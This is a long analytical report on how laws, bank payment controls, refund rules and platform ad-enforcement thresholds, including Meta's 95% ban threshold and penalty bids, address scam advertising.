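| UK Online Safety Act | Inadequate systems against fraudulent ads | Victim or bank | Draft codes, final version due by mid-2027 | None yet |
| Singapore's Online Criminal Harms Act | Disobeying a specific order | Victim or bank | Two orders to Meta | Fewer scams using the listed officials; no figure for losses |
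| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Failing to take reasonable steps against scams | Company at fault may have to compensate the victim | Parliament passed the Act in February 2025 | None yet |
| US consumer protection suits | Deceiving users or taking part in the fraud | Victim, unless a court orders restitution | Several suits pending | None yet |

### The European Union

In its preliminary findings of 3 December, the European Commission said that millions of deceptive ads had generated billions of impressions in the EU. It found that the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk reports and that Meta had failed to learn from experience. The Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers and to exchange warnings about suspicious content with banks and other trusted organisations before people lose money.

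If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. Based on the 2025 figure, that is about $12 billion, far more than the $1 billion Meta expected. Removing all high-risk scams would cost Meta less than keeping them if the chance of the maximum fine were above 58% every year, or 29% if Meta won back half the lost income. But the EU accounts for only part of Meta's income from these scams. If its share were a fifth, or $1.4 billion, a 12% chance each year would be enough.

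Fines this large take a long time to impose, and the Commission rarely has reason to impose the maximum. It opened the case in April 2024 and still has to consider Meta's reply and consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. At $7 billion a year, Meta would have earned about $18 billion worldwide from high-risk scam ads during the investigation so far. Victims would not receive any of the money from a fine.

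In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on EU payment rules that would require a platform to repay banks for refunds to defrauded customers if it knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. In the consumer groups' test, Meta rejected nearly 43% of reports. Under these rules, a platform that rejected a report of a real scam could have to repay the banks that refunded the victims.

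Making platforms liable only once a scam is reported does little about scams that nobody reports in time. The deepfake Musk stream of June 2024 took more than $50,000 in about two hours, and a platform that received a report halfway through could reasonably argue that it had no time to act. Such rules work much better for ads that run for days or weeks.

### Britain

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires the largest social media and search services to prevent people from encountering fraudulent ads and to minimise the time such ads stay up, as a government minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Advertising* (2025). A platform can therefore break the law without anyone losing money. Ofcom can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide revenue under the Act.

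Ofcom published its draft codes on 10 July 2026 and took comments until 2 October (Ofcom, *Consultation*, 2026). They contain nearly 40 measures, by PPC Land's count. A platform would have to work out which signs suggest that an ad or account is fraudulent, check that people opening ad accounts work for the organisations they claim to represent, and confirm that financial advertisers are legally allowed to sell their products. It would also have to protect honest advertisers' accounts from hijackers and stop banned advertisers from returning.

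Ofcom also wants platforms that offer AI tools for making ads to test how scammers could misuse those tools. Horwitz, the Reuters reporter, demonstrated the risk in November 2025 by submitting an ad that asked whether viewers wanted to earn 10% a week on their money. Meta's Advantage+ system offered ten AI-made variants with new pictures and more persuasive text, including the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Horwitz declined them, but a scammer could have accepted them all at once.

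The codes cover only paid ads, so a giveaway scam on a hijacked YouTube channel would come under other parts of the Act. Ofcom found that no major platform has all the proposed measures in place. It expects the measures to be expensive but worth the cost, given that fraud of all kinds costs Britain about £9.2 billion a year, though PPC Land puts the losses from fraudulent ads at only £200 million. Ofcom plans to publish its final decisions by mid-2027, about four years after Parliament passed the Act.

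A regulator that judges platforms' systems also needs reliable information about the ads they show. Meta's staff wanted to remove the scam ads that Japanese officials were likely to find in its ad library. They identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. After a few months they found fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none on the last four days. Meta then made similar keyword lists for other countries.

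Stone said there was nothing misleading about this, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms and not just from the library. The deletions protected people who would have seen those ads, but an official who used the same searches to count scams would have got a number that was much too low. Ofcom's draft would give experts a better ad library and a dedicated channel for reporting fraud, but neither would fix the undercount unless regulators could also draw their own random samples of ads.

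### Singapore and Australia

In September 2025 Singapore's police gave Meta six days to strengthen face matching for key government office holders on Facebook and to prioritize reports from users in Singapore. The Ministry of Home Affairs announced this in *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025). It was the first order of its kind under the Act. In the previous year the police had disrupted about 2,000 Facebook ads and accounts that impersonated such officials. In the first half of 2025, cases in which scammers posed as government officials rose by about 200% and losses by about 90%, according to Fintech News Singapore.

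The police then saw fewer Facebook scams using the listed officials, but scammers began to impersonate people who were not on the list. A second order, dated 27 January 2026, added the remaining office holders and anyone the police considered likely to be impersonated, including people for whom someone had already filed a police report. It also required Meta to introduce face matching for notable Facebook users by the end of June, according to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs. The wider list makes it harder for scammers to switch to another real person, but they can still invent one.

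If a court convicts Meta of disobeying an order, it can fine the company up to S$1 million, plus up to S$100,000 for each further day. Over a full year, the fine could reach S$37.5 million, a tiny fraction of Meta's income. The order may have worked anyway because matching a short list of officials costs Meta little and the police can easily check whether it has done so. A small fine can be enough to enforce a narrow duty like this, but it would be much less effective if complying meant giving up a large part of a company's revenue, as Meta's staff feared when Taiwan threatened a fine for every unverified scam ad.

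In Singapore, scam cases on the five services with special duties under the Act (Meta, Carousell, Telegram, WeChat and TikTok) fell by 36.5% in 2025, from 31,184 to 19,787, according to Assistant Commissioner E of the Singapore police, quoted in Singapore Law Watch's *Over 9 in 10 pieces of criminal cybercontent taken down were scams*. All reported scam cases fell from 51,501 to 37,308, so cases elsewhere fell by about 14%.

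The gap between 36.5% and 14% is consistent with the Act having an effect, but it can't be credited to face matching, because the first order came only in late September and covered a single type of scam. The figures also count cases, and fewer victims can still lose more money.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework comes closest to dividing the loss among everyone who could have prevented it. The 2025 Act lets the government require banks, telephone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. Penalties can reach about A$50 million, and victims can seek compensation from companies that fail in these duties. The Act doesn't bind an industry until the government designates it.

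### Lawsuits in the United States

Section 230 of a 1996 communications law gives platforms in the United States a defence that they lack elsewhere. It prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of content that someone else supplied. Two rulings by Judge Richard Seeborg in California on 24 March 2026 show where this protection may end. Goldman (2026), a law professor, analyses them in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*.

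In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors sued after losing money in a "pump-and-dump" scheme, in which criminals push up the price of a cheap share and then sell their own holdings. The scheme's ads featured well-known figures such as Kevin O'Leary, an investor on the television programme *Shark Tank*, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026). The investors alleged that Meta's AI tools had generated some of the ads' text and images. Seeborg held that Section 230 did not protect Meta if this was true, because Meta would have helped to create the ads. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs said scammers had used their likenesses in ads that Meta's algorithms then spread. Seeborg dismissed that case because Meta's tools were neutral and only the scammers had chosen the content.

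Meta argued in *Bouck* that software had reviewed the ads, so the company could not have known they were fraudulent. Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to use software and could not use that choice to claim ignorance. Goldman thinks Seeborg dismissed the argument too quickly, without explaining when a company knows what its software has processed. That question matters for any law that makes platforms liable only for scams they knew about.

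The investors' success ended on 11 June, when Seeborg dismissed their case too, under a 1998 federal law that bars many class actions about false statements made to sell listed shares. To get past Section 230, the investors had to show that Meta helped make the false statements, and the 1998 law then barred the claim. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July.

The 1998 law would probably not block lawsuits over sham cures or fake trading sites that never bought real shares, which are much more typical of deepfake impersonation scams. Meta still relies on Section 230, including against financial advisers whose faces appeared in fake ads (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*).

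Public authorities can instead sue Meta over its own statements about how safe its platforms are. The US Virgin Islands was the first to do so over scams, in December 2025. According to the U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *V.I. Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Meta to Protect Children*, the complaint alleges that Meta detected ads it believed to be fraudulent and charged the advertisers extra instead of removing them. The territory is seeking civil penalties, an order to end the practice, and the profits Meta made from it.

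Santa Clara County followed in May 2026 and also asked for restitution to victims (Fortune, 2026). On 22 October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). Meta called that suit unfounded and said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year.

The Consumer Federation of America is suing Meta in Washington, DC. According to Winters, who works for the group, Meta has asked the court to dismiss the case, citing Section 230 and the terms users accept when they open an account.

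None of these cases has produced a judgment on scam ads, but a privacy case suggests how large the penalty could be. On 21 October a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion, after a jury found that what Meta had told users about their data violated the state's consumer laws more than 43 million times (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). At that rate, about $580 per violation, 12 million violations would cost Meta a year's income from high-risk scam ads, and its staff estimated that users saw 15 billion such ads every day. A court might count misleading statements or deceived users instead of ads, and Meta expects to win its appeal, but the $1 billion in expected penalties now looks far too low.

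### Objections to liability

Platforms would block too many honest ads if they had to pay for every scam. Suppose an ad would earn a platform $100 but would cost victims $1,400 if it were a scam, the same ratio as in the Sapphire case. A fully liable platform would save money by blocking any ad with more than about a 7% chance of being a scam. Among ads with a 10% chance, it would turn away nine honest advertisers for each scammer. Small businesses without a track record would suffer most, because platforms have the least evidence that they are genuine.

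Lawmakers can reduce this effect by making the platform pay only part of the loss. If it owed a quarter of the loss, it would block ads with more than a 29% chance of being fraudulent. Lawmakers can also make the platform liable only once it knows about the scam, as the EU's payment rules do, although competitors might then file false reports to get each other's ads removed. Ofcom's plan to give expert organisations their own reporting channel would help platforms decide which reports to trust. A platform that doubts an ad can ask the advertiser for proof of identity before deciding whether to block it.

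Critics also worry that people will take less care if they expect a refund. That is a reasonable concern about people who knowingly take risks, but victims of a deepfake usually think they are following the advice of someone they trust. Mark believed he had made an £80,000 profit, so the possibility of a refund would hardly have influenced him. Fake refund claims are a more serious problem, and a law can deal with them by requiring evidence of the ad and the payment. It can also reduce refunds for people who ignored a specific warning. Fines and most of the US suits avoid these problems because they don't automatically give victims any money.

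Large platforms can afford lawyers, reviewers and compensation, while a small video service might have to close after one expensive scam. The EU therefore requires only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks, and Britain's ad codes cover only the largest services. But scammers can move to services below the threshold. Singapore can respond by extending its orders to other platforms, which its Ministry of Home Affairs said it was considering when it issued its first order.

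## Stopping the payment instead of the video

Scammers can move their videos to a platform that no law covers, but their victims still have to send them money. Several security researchers therefore think the payment is the better place to intervene. A new ad account or landing page costs little, while most victims keep using the bank or cryptocurrency exchange they already had. Liu and colleagues traced more than half of the payments to giveaway scams back to exchanges, and they argue that scammers probably can't influence which exchange a victim uses. Mark is a partial exception, since he opened a new account at his "broker's" request.

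Faster payments have made scam payments harder to stop because banks have little time to act when money arrives within seconds. *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting* (2024), a nationally representative survey in 12 countries, supports the theory that real-time transfers help scams spread, although a survey can't prove causation.

### How a bank can interrupt a transfer

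A British bank has several chances to stop a transfer or get the money back:

1. The customer enters the payee's name and account details. A service called Confirmation of Payee checks whether the name matches the one on the receiving account.
2. The bank's software estimates the risk from the amount, the customer's profile and the type of scam it might be.
3. If the risk is high, the app shows a warning, or the bank holds the payment while a specialist phones the customer.
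4. The receiving bank looks for signs that the account belongs to a money mule, someone whose account criminals use to collect and pass on stolen money. It can delay the payment or freeze the account.
5. Once the victim reports the fraud, the sending bank alerts the receiving bank, which tries to freeze whatever is left.

The name check works best against someone who poses as a known payee but gives their own account number. A fake investment company can pass the check by giving victims the real name on the mule's account. Theresa could have seen a perfect match when she sent £10,000 to a supposed clothing business.

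British fraud figures fit this pattern. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, losses to fake invoices and to criminals posing as bosses, police or bank staff fell to record lows in 2025, while losses to fake sellers, investments and romances reached record highs. Banks were also tightening other controls, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the name check.

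Freezing accounts recovers little of the stolen money. Banks recovered some money in 28% of cases and got back 16% of the value of the claims they had to refund, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by Britain's Payment Systems Regulator. Criminals often pass the money through a second mule account, and banks told Frontier that they had done less to stop these onward transfers than to block the original payment.

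### Payment warnings and delays

The largest published field test of warnings took place on Alipay, China's biggest third-party payment service. In *Mental States*, researchers interviewed fraud victims and used what they learned to write two new warnings. For two months, Alipay randomly showed one warning to about 43,000 users and the other to about 153,000, all of whom were making payments its software had flagged as risky. About four million others saw the existing warning, which told people to "Beware of Fraud" and listed common scams.

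The new warnings were more direct. One told users that the transaction was "highly likely to be deceptive". The other said they might be the victim of a scam and suggested checking the order on the official platform before paying.

The fraud rate after a warning fell from 0.24 to 0.13 with the first text and to 0.17 with the second. The researchers did not state the unit, but their statistical tests only make sense if these are percentages. If so, frauds per 10,000 warnings fell from 24 to 13 with the first text (46%) and to 17 with the second (29%). The paper reports larger improvements, which don't match its own rates.

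More people also abandoned legitimate payments. With the first text, the share of warnings followed by a legitimate payment fell from 94.6% to 90.4%. For every 10,000 warnings, that text prevented 11 frauds and stopped about 420 legitimate payments, or 38 for each fraud prevented. Many of these customers may have paid later.

*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) describes a British experiment that tested changes to a banking app. It analysed 8,958 adults who used a simulated app to handle three payment requests, one of them fraudulent, and earned rewards for paying genuine requests and refusing fake ones. Some versions of the app had prominent buttons for cancelling a payment, saving it for later or calling the bank. Others showed warnings mainly when a payment looked risky.

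| Version of the app | Made the fraudulent payment | Legitimate payments made |
|---|---|---|
| Usual design | 22% | 57% |
| Warnings mainly on risky payments | No significant change | 65% |
| Extra buttons | 10% | About 43% |
| Extra buttons and risk-based warnings | 4% | 50% |

Messages that stressed how much money the customer could lose reduced fraudulent payments by only 18%. Their effect faded when the fraud came third, perhaps because participants had grown used to them, but the buttons still worked. Giving customers an easy way out of a payment seems to help more than showing them more text about fraud.

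The experiment probably overstates how well this would work against a deepfake scam. Participants knew that some requests might be fake, and even with the usual design they refused 43% of the genuine ones. The scenarios involved a kitchen invoice, a laptop and a tax bill, and none involved an investment or a broker on the phone.

Coaching is the main reason to expect worse results in practice. In the Alipay interviews, 53% of victims had seen a warning, 35% had skipped it and 12% had asked the scammer about it. Many assumed it was a general notice that didn't apply to them. A victim who trusts the broker more than the bank may treat a warning as something to get past, as Theresa did when she lied about the purpose of her payment. Some banks now have specialists phone customers to talk them out of the scam, a practice they call "breaking the spell".

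A payment delay doesn't have to persuade the victim straight away. In *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026), a study of a different kind of fraud, time pressure was the cue most strongly associated with paying, and the researchers called for randomised trials of cooling-off periods. Li and Meng registered such a trial, *How to Combat Cyber Scams?* (2023), to compare a 15-minute wait with several kinds of warning among about 150,000 users of a large Chinese payment platform, but the registry contains no results. A 15-minute wait might stop people paying into a live giveaway scam that promises to double their money only while the stream lasts, but it would do little against a retention agent who has been phoning the victim for a month.

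### Britain's compulsory refunds

Britain has given banks a financial reason to use these controls. Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into making a bank transfer. As of June 2026 no other country required this, according to Reuters.

The sending firm normally has to pay within five business days and can deduct up to £100. It then recovers half of the refund from the firm that received the money. A victim who lost £27,000, as Mark did, would get at least £26,900, with each firm covering about half. Firms must refund up to £85,000 per claim but can refuse customers who did not take enough care, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that affected their ability to protect themselves.

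Before the rules, receiving firms generally paid nothing, so they had little reason to look for money mules. One firm that had not previously refunded most victims told Frontier that the new liability prompted its chief executive to review its fraud controls. It introduced payment holds, new detection models and clearer name-check messages, and its losses were about 50% below its forecast.

Frontier collected data from 23 firms that handle 95% of Britain's fast bank transfers. It compared the first year under the rules with 2023, adjusting for a summer peak in fraud. It left out the months in between because some firms had already begun to prepare. The monthly value of APP scams was 21% lower, equivalent to £73 million a year. The share of losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%.

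The rules covered every firm at once, so Frontier had no control group. Its best evidence that the rules reduced fraud is that the firms with the most to lose improved the most. The five that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. Some of this could have happened without the rules, because firms with weak controls had more room to improve and unusually bad results tend not to last.

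The 21% figure is almost no help for deepfake investment scams. To compare the two periods fairly, Frontier counted only scams reported within six months. Victims of investment scams may take up to 18 months on average to report them, according to 594 cases from Refundee, a company that represents victims. Frontier concluded that it couldn't yet measure the trend for these scams. Many victims may also miss out on a refund because they have to claim within 13 months of the payment.

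The rules also exclude payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and foreign accounts. They cover someone who moves money to their own account at another bank and pays a scammer's British account from there, but not someone who uses the second account to buy bitcoin. The PSR (2026) reports a refund rate of 88%, well above Frontier's 65%, partly because the regulator counts only claims that firms judged eligible. Nearly a third of the 438,300 claims customers made in the first 18 months were out of scope.

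Some scams have probably moved to the excluded routes. Losses to APP scams in which victims sent money abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the refund rules caused all of that increase, it would offset more than half of the £73 million fall. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from about £59 million to £153 million. But they had been rising since mid-2023, before the rules, and Frontier's main figure already includes many of them.

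Banks spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on extra controls and administration. After allowing for displacement abroad and for scams that victims had not yet reported, Frontier put the net benefit at between minus £4 million and £8 million a year. It thought the true figure was probably positive, because fraud might have grown without the rules.

Frontier found no evidence that people took less care because they expected a refund. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution, though some said the test was hard to apply. Only 24% of consumers knew about the refund rules in January 2025, so most could not have been relying on them, though that might change as awareness grows.

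The extra checks mainly affected riskier payments, such as transfers abroad or to exchanges, and use of fast transfers kept growing. The PSR had expected delays and friction to cost consumers £6 million to £25 million a year, which Frontier did not measure. The PSR planned to begin a formal consultation on the rules in December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

### Blocking transfers to scam wallets

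Nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer, so an exchange has to stop a scam payment before sending it. When a customer enters a destination address, the exchange can compare it with a list of known scam wallets and refuse the payment or show a warning. Coinbase's response to the fake Tesla stream in October 2026 shows how effective this can be when an exchange learns of a scam in time.

Scammers can weaken such lists by changing addresses. In Liu and colleagues' data, the 671 payments linked to Twitter went to 68 addresses, while the 638 linked to YouTube went to 271. If every exchange had blocked each address immediately after its first victim paid, they would have prevented up to 90% of the Twitter payments but only 58% of the YouTube ones. To do better, exchanges would need to collect addresses from the landing pages before anyone pays, as the researchers' software did.

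Liu and colleagues also suggest warnings on large transfers, although they did not test them. The largest 147 YouTube payments, fewer than a quarter of the total, made up 90% of the money. An exchange could therefore protect most of the money by holding only large transfers to unfamiliar addresses. Scammers might respond by asking for several smaller payments, and Frontier found some evidence of this in British bank fraud. It is unclear how many legitimate customers such a rule would delay.

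Exchanges have fewer chances to freeze the money later. Only 4% of the addresses the scammers sent their takings to clearly belonged to an exchange, although most of the others were unidentified.

### Sharing data between banks and platforms

Banks learn which payments were fraudulent. Platforms rarely find this out, but they can see the ads and accounts that led to those payments. If a defrauded customer gives the bank the address of the landing page, the bank can pass it to the platform, which can search for every account that promoted it. Cloaking doesn't help the scammer here, because the victim has already seen the real page.

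In a six-month test with Meta, the British banks NatWest and Metro Bank shared 185 web addresses, and Meta removed about 20,000 accounts, or roughly 108 for each address (Meta, 2024). The accounts included a network that sold fake concert tickets. In Australia, 102 reports from an intelligence-sharing body run by the main banks led Meta to remove about 8,000 celebrity-bait ads in around six months, according to Reuters' *Meta, Australian banks tout progress on taking down 'celeb bait' scam ads* (2024).

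The results suggest that a single report can expose a large operation that Meta's systems had missed. But Meta did not say how many people the accounts had defrauded, how quickly the scammers replaced the accounts or whether losses fell. UK Finance reports that shared intelligence increased one major platform's detection of fraudulent ads by 30%, but it does not name the platform or give the starting rate. If the platform had been catching 40 of every 100 such ads, for example, it would now catch 52.

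Bank reports also arrive late, because a victim has to lose money, realise it and tell the bank first. By then, a celebrity-bait ad has often finished running, so the reports are more useful for finding the same scammer's other accounts.

Platforms stand to gain from the argument for stopping payments, because if removed ads reappear elsewhere, it seems to follow that banks should do more. Nathaniel Gleicher, Meta's head of counter-fraud, has argued for cooperation, saying banks have "unique information" that Meta can use to train its systems.

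The banks reply that the fraud usually begins on someone else's service. UK Finance complains of an "asymmetry of liability", because banks have to refund customers while other industries profit from the scams. By its figures, 66% of APP fraud cases in 2025 began online and another 17% through phone networks, but the online cases accounted for only 32% of the money, since many were small purchase scams. Banks could not trace the origin of another 24% of losses, and the figures rely on victims' accounts of where the fraud started.

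Both sides have a point, but making banks solely responsible would leave platforms with little reason to act on the reports they receive. The EU's provisional payment rules would divide responsibility between them, so banks would gain from reporting scam ads quickly and platforms would lose money by ignoring those reports.

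## How certain a platform must be before it blocks an advertiser

Measures against scams also affect innocent people. In the Alipay trial, the more effective warning stopped about 38 legitimate payments for each fraud it prevented. That may be acceptable, because many of those customers could pay later. But an honest business can lose its customers if it loses its advertising account, so platforms want to be much more certain before they ban an advertiser.

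According to internal documents reported by Reuters, Meta bans an advertiser only if its automated systems estimate at least a 95% chance of fraud. If those estimates are accurate, Meta bans at most one honest advertiser for every 19 scammers.

Critics find this far too cautious. In February 2026, four members of the US House of Representatives, writing for the bipartisan Stop Scams Caucus (2026), told Mark Zuckerberg they were concerned that Meta's thresholds had let criminal networks profit at consumers' expense. The Oversight Board had already made a similar complaint about fake celebrity endorsements.

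### From a new account to a ban

A platform first checks advertisers when they open an account. There is no ad to review yet, so it has little evidence beyond the payment details and, if it asks for one, an identity document. In 2024, Google improved its language models to detect fraud at this stage from signs such as illegitimate payment information, according to its head of ads safety (Rodriguez, 2025, *Our 2024 Ads Safety Report shows how we use AI*).

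Next, the advertiser submits an ad with a link to a landing page. Software examines both and combines the results with the account's history to estimate the chance of fraud. Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* lists account age, behavioural cues and campaign patterns among the signals its models use. These signals help against deepfakes because they don't depend on recognising a face or finding traces of editing. Account age remains useful even when cloaking hides the landing page from Google. By the end of 2025, Google was reviewing most of its Responsive Search Ads, a text format, as soon as advertisers submitted them.

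Human reviewers take the unclear cases. While an ad waits for review, the platform must either hold it, which may delay an honest business, or run it, which exposes users to a possible scam. This choice matters more when the queue is long. In its preliminary findings, the European Commission asked Meta to give its reviewers more resources and better training.

An ad that passes review enters an auction whenever there is space to show it. Meta's software tries to match ads to each user's interests, so people who click on a scam ad are likely to see more scam ads.

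Users can report an ad once it is running. Google says it acted on more than four times as many user reports in 2025 as in 2024. In 2025, a Meta employee began a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams. Reuters checked five accounts from one report and found two of them still live more than six months later. One of the two was advertising unlicensed online casinos. Meta took both down after Reuters asked about them.

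Platforms ban an advertiser whose account collects enough strikes for violations or gets a high enough fraud score. A ban stops all of the advertiser's ads at once. Scammers can often open another account, but an honest business probably has only one and no practice at replacing it, so a wrongful ban may hurt the business more than a justified ban hurts a scammer.

### The rule for blocking

Let *p* be the chance that an advertiser is a fraudster, *H* the harm from letting a scammer through and *C* the cost of banning an honest advertiser. A ban is a mistake only if the advertiser is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Letting the advertiser continue has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. The platform should ban when:

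*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Adding *p* × *C* to both sides gives *p* × (*C* + *H*) > *C*, or:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. For a 95% threshold, *C* must be 19 times *H*, because 19 / (19 + 1) = 0.95. By using that threshold, Meta therefore treats a wrongful ban as 19 times as bad as a missed scammer. The same rule gives the 7% threshold for a platform that has to refund victims, with $100 of lost income as *C* and $1,400 of victims' losses as *H*.

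The effect of the threshold depends on how many suspects fall just below it. For example, a platform might have 800 suspects with accurate scores: 100 at 98%, 100 at 90%, 200 at 65% and 400 at 35%. Of these, 458 would be scammers and 342 would be honest. The last two columns of the table show the total mistakes, first counting them equally and then counting each wrongful ban 19 times.

| Ban at or above | Scammers banned | Scammers missed | Honest advertisers banned | Mistakes, counted equally | Mistakes, wrongful bans × 19 |
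|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98 | 360 | 2 | 362 | 398 |
| 50% | 318 | 140 | 82 | 222 | 1,698 |
| 20% | 458 | 0 | 342 | 342 | 6,498 |

Compared with the 50% threshold, the 95% threshold spares 80 honest advertisers and lets through another 220 scammers.

The threshold is justified only if a wrongful ban does 19 times as much harm as a missed scammer. The Sapphire call centres expected at least $14,000 from the average depositor. If each missed scammer found one such victim, a wrongful ban would have to cost the advertiser $266,000, which is hard to believe for a small shop. If only one missed scammer in 20 found a victim, the figure would be $13,300, and a business that relies on Facebook for its customers could plausibly lose that much in a few weeks.

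The platform doesn't bear most of the cost of either a missed scam or a wrongful ban. It earns ad revenue from the scams it misses and loses a paying customer when it wrongly bans an advertiser. Meta's 95% threshold is much easier to explain by its own finances than by the combined losses of everyone involved.

The ratio of 19 also depends on Meta's scores being accurate. If only 80 of every 100 advertisers with a score of 95% were scammers, Meta would be treating a wrongful ban as four times as bad as letting a scammer keep advertising. Meta has not published a comparison of its scores with how many advertisers turned out to be scammers.

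A single sign is rarely enough to make a platform 95% certain that an ad is a scam, because scams are rare among all ads. In the invented example of 100,000 ads, an ad flagged by a good detector had a 48% chance of being a scam. To reach 95%, the platform would need a second, independent sign about 21 times as common among scammers as among honest advertisers. A match with a celebrity's face might not be enough, since honest advertisers use celebrities too. A landing page that asks for a deposit in the celebrity's name would be much stronger evidence.

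Platforms can also lower the threshold by reversing wrongful bans faster. Google advertisers who appealed against a suspension used to wait days or weeks, with no ads running in the meantime. In November 2025 Google said it now resolved 99% of appeals within 24 hours, according to PPC Land. If a wrongful ban lasts one day instead of two weeks, and does proportionally less harm, a platform that had considered it 19 times as harmful as a missed scam would now consider it about 1.4 times as harmful. Its threshold would fall from 95% to 58%. This works only if reviewers reject scammers' appeals, which is difficult when a scammer has replaced the deepfake with a harmless image.

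### Charging suspected scammers more

In 2024 Meta introduced penalty bids, another way to deal with advertisers below the 95% threshold. Before an auction, Meta's software estimates the chance that each advertiser is committing fraud, and likely scammers who fall short of a ban have to pay more to win. Meta staff described penalty bids that summer as a centrepiece of the company's work against scams.

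Meta has not published its formula, so the following auction is an illustration. Three advertisers want to reach the same 1,000 people. A scammer bids $12, a shoe shop $9 and a bakery $6. The winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Meta applies the penalty by cutting the scammer's bid by a percentage before it compares the three.

| Treatment of the scammer | The $12 bid counts as | Winner | Meta receives |
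|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | $12.00 | Scammer | $9.00 |
| 20% penalty | $9.60 | Scammer | $11.25 |
| 40% penalty | $7.20 | Shoe shop | $7.20 |
| Ban | No bid | Shoe shop | $6.00 |

With the 20% penalty, the scammer still wins but has to pay $11.25, because 80% of $11.25 is the shoe shop's $9. Meta earns more and users see the same scam, as they would with any penalty below 25% in this auction. The 40% penalty keeps the scam off the screen, and Meta still earns $1.20 more than it would after a ban.

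The County of Santa Clara's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) alleges that scammers who pay penalty bids displace honest ads and drive up prices for honest advertisers. In the example, the scammer displaces the shoe shop at 20%. At 40%, the shop wins but pays $7.20 instead of the $6 it would have paid if Meta had banned the scammer.

A penalty's effect also depends on how profitable the scam is. A scammer who could afford to bid $20 would still win after a 40% penalty and pay $15. Affiliates of the Sapphire network could spend about $70 per registration, so some of them could probably have paid a large surcharge. Penalty bids are likely to drive out the least profitable scams first and leave the ones that take the most from each victim.

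Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the penalties were meant to reduce scam advertising by making suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said tests in the months after the programme began showed a decline in scam reports and a slight decline in total ad revenue, but he gave no figures for either. In the example, Meta's income falls only when the scammer loses the auction, so a fall in revenue suggests that the penalties kept some scam ads from appearing. A comparison with banning the same advertisers would be more useful. The Stop Scams Caucus asked Meta for evidence that higher prices deter fraud as well as more proactive methods do.

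Meta also applied the penalty to an advertiser it had strong reasons to ban. In 2024 it found that more than half of the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules on deceptive practices. Meta kept the customer and charged it more. Meta says it later cut ties but gave no date. Reuters searched for Beijing Tengze's headquarters as far as a residential street in a mountain town almost two hours from Beijing, and found that the listed address did not exist.

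### Strikes and the limit on lost revenue

A platform should ban an advertiser for repeated violations even when no single one is conclusive. According to a 2024 document, Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for promoting financial fraud. Some larger spenders, which Meta classed as "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes and keep advertising.

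Eight flags are a lot of evidence. If half of all flags were wrong, and each mistake was independent of the others, the chance that five flags were all wrong would be 1 in 32, or about 3%, which would be enough to pass Meta's 95% threshold. After eight flags the chance would be 1 in 256. In practice the mistakes are not independent, because a legitimate broker whose ads resemble a scam will be flagged repeatedly for the same reason. That is a good reason to have someone look at the account after the second or third flag.

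Large advertisers need a higher limit on flagged ads because they run many more ads. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate ads, an honest retailer with 50,000 ads would get about 500 flags. A fairer rule would use the share of an advertiser's ads that break the rules instead of the number.

Rob Leathern, the former Facebook executive who ran its verification of political advertisers, suggests a similar rule for the agencies that bring Meta its customers. He says Meta could measure each agency's violation rate and drop those above a set level every quarter or year (Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic*). Under a rule like this for advertisers, Beijing Tengze would have lost its account, while the honest retailer with 500 flags would have kept its own.

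Meta also limited how much revenue its enforcement could cost. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of Meta's revenue in the first half of that year. This came to about $135 million out of $90 billion and included revenue from honest ads that the team blocked by mistake. The manager in charge wrote, "Let's be cautious." Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

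If the team did treat the $135 million as a limit, that limit would have mattered more than the 95% threshold. High-risk scam ads brought Meta about $3.5 billion every six months, so the team could have blocked less than 4% of them by revenue, even if it made no mistakes. Four scam campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month. Unless other advertisers bought the space, removing those four alone would have reached the limit in about two months. Meta removed them anyway, which fits Stone's account.

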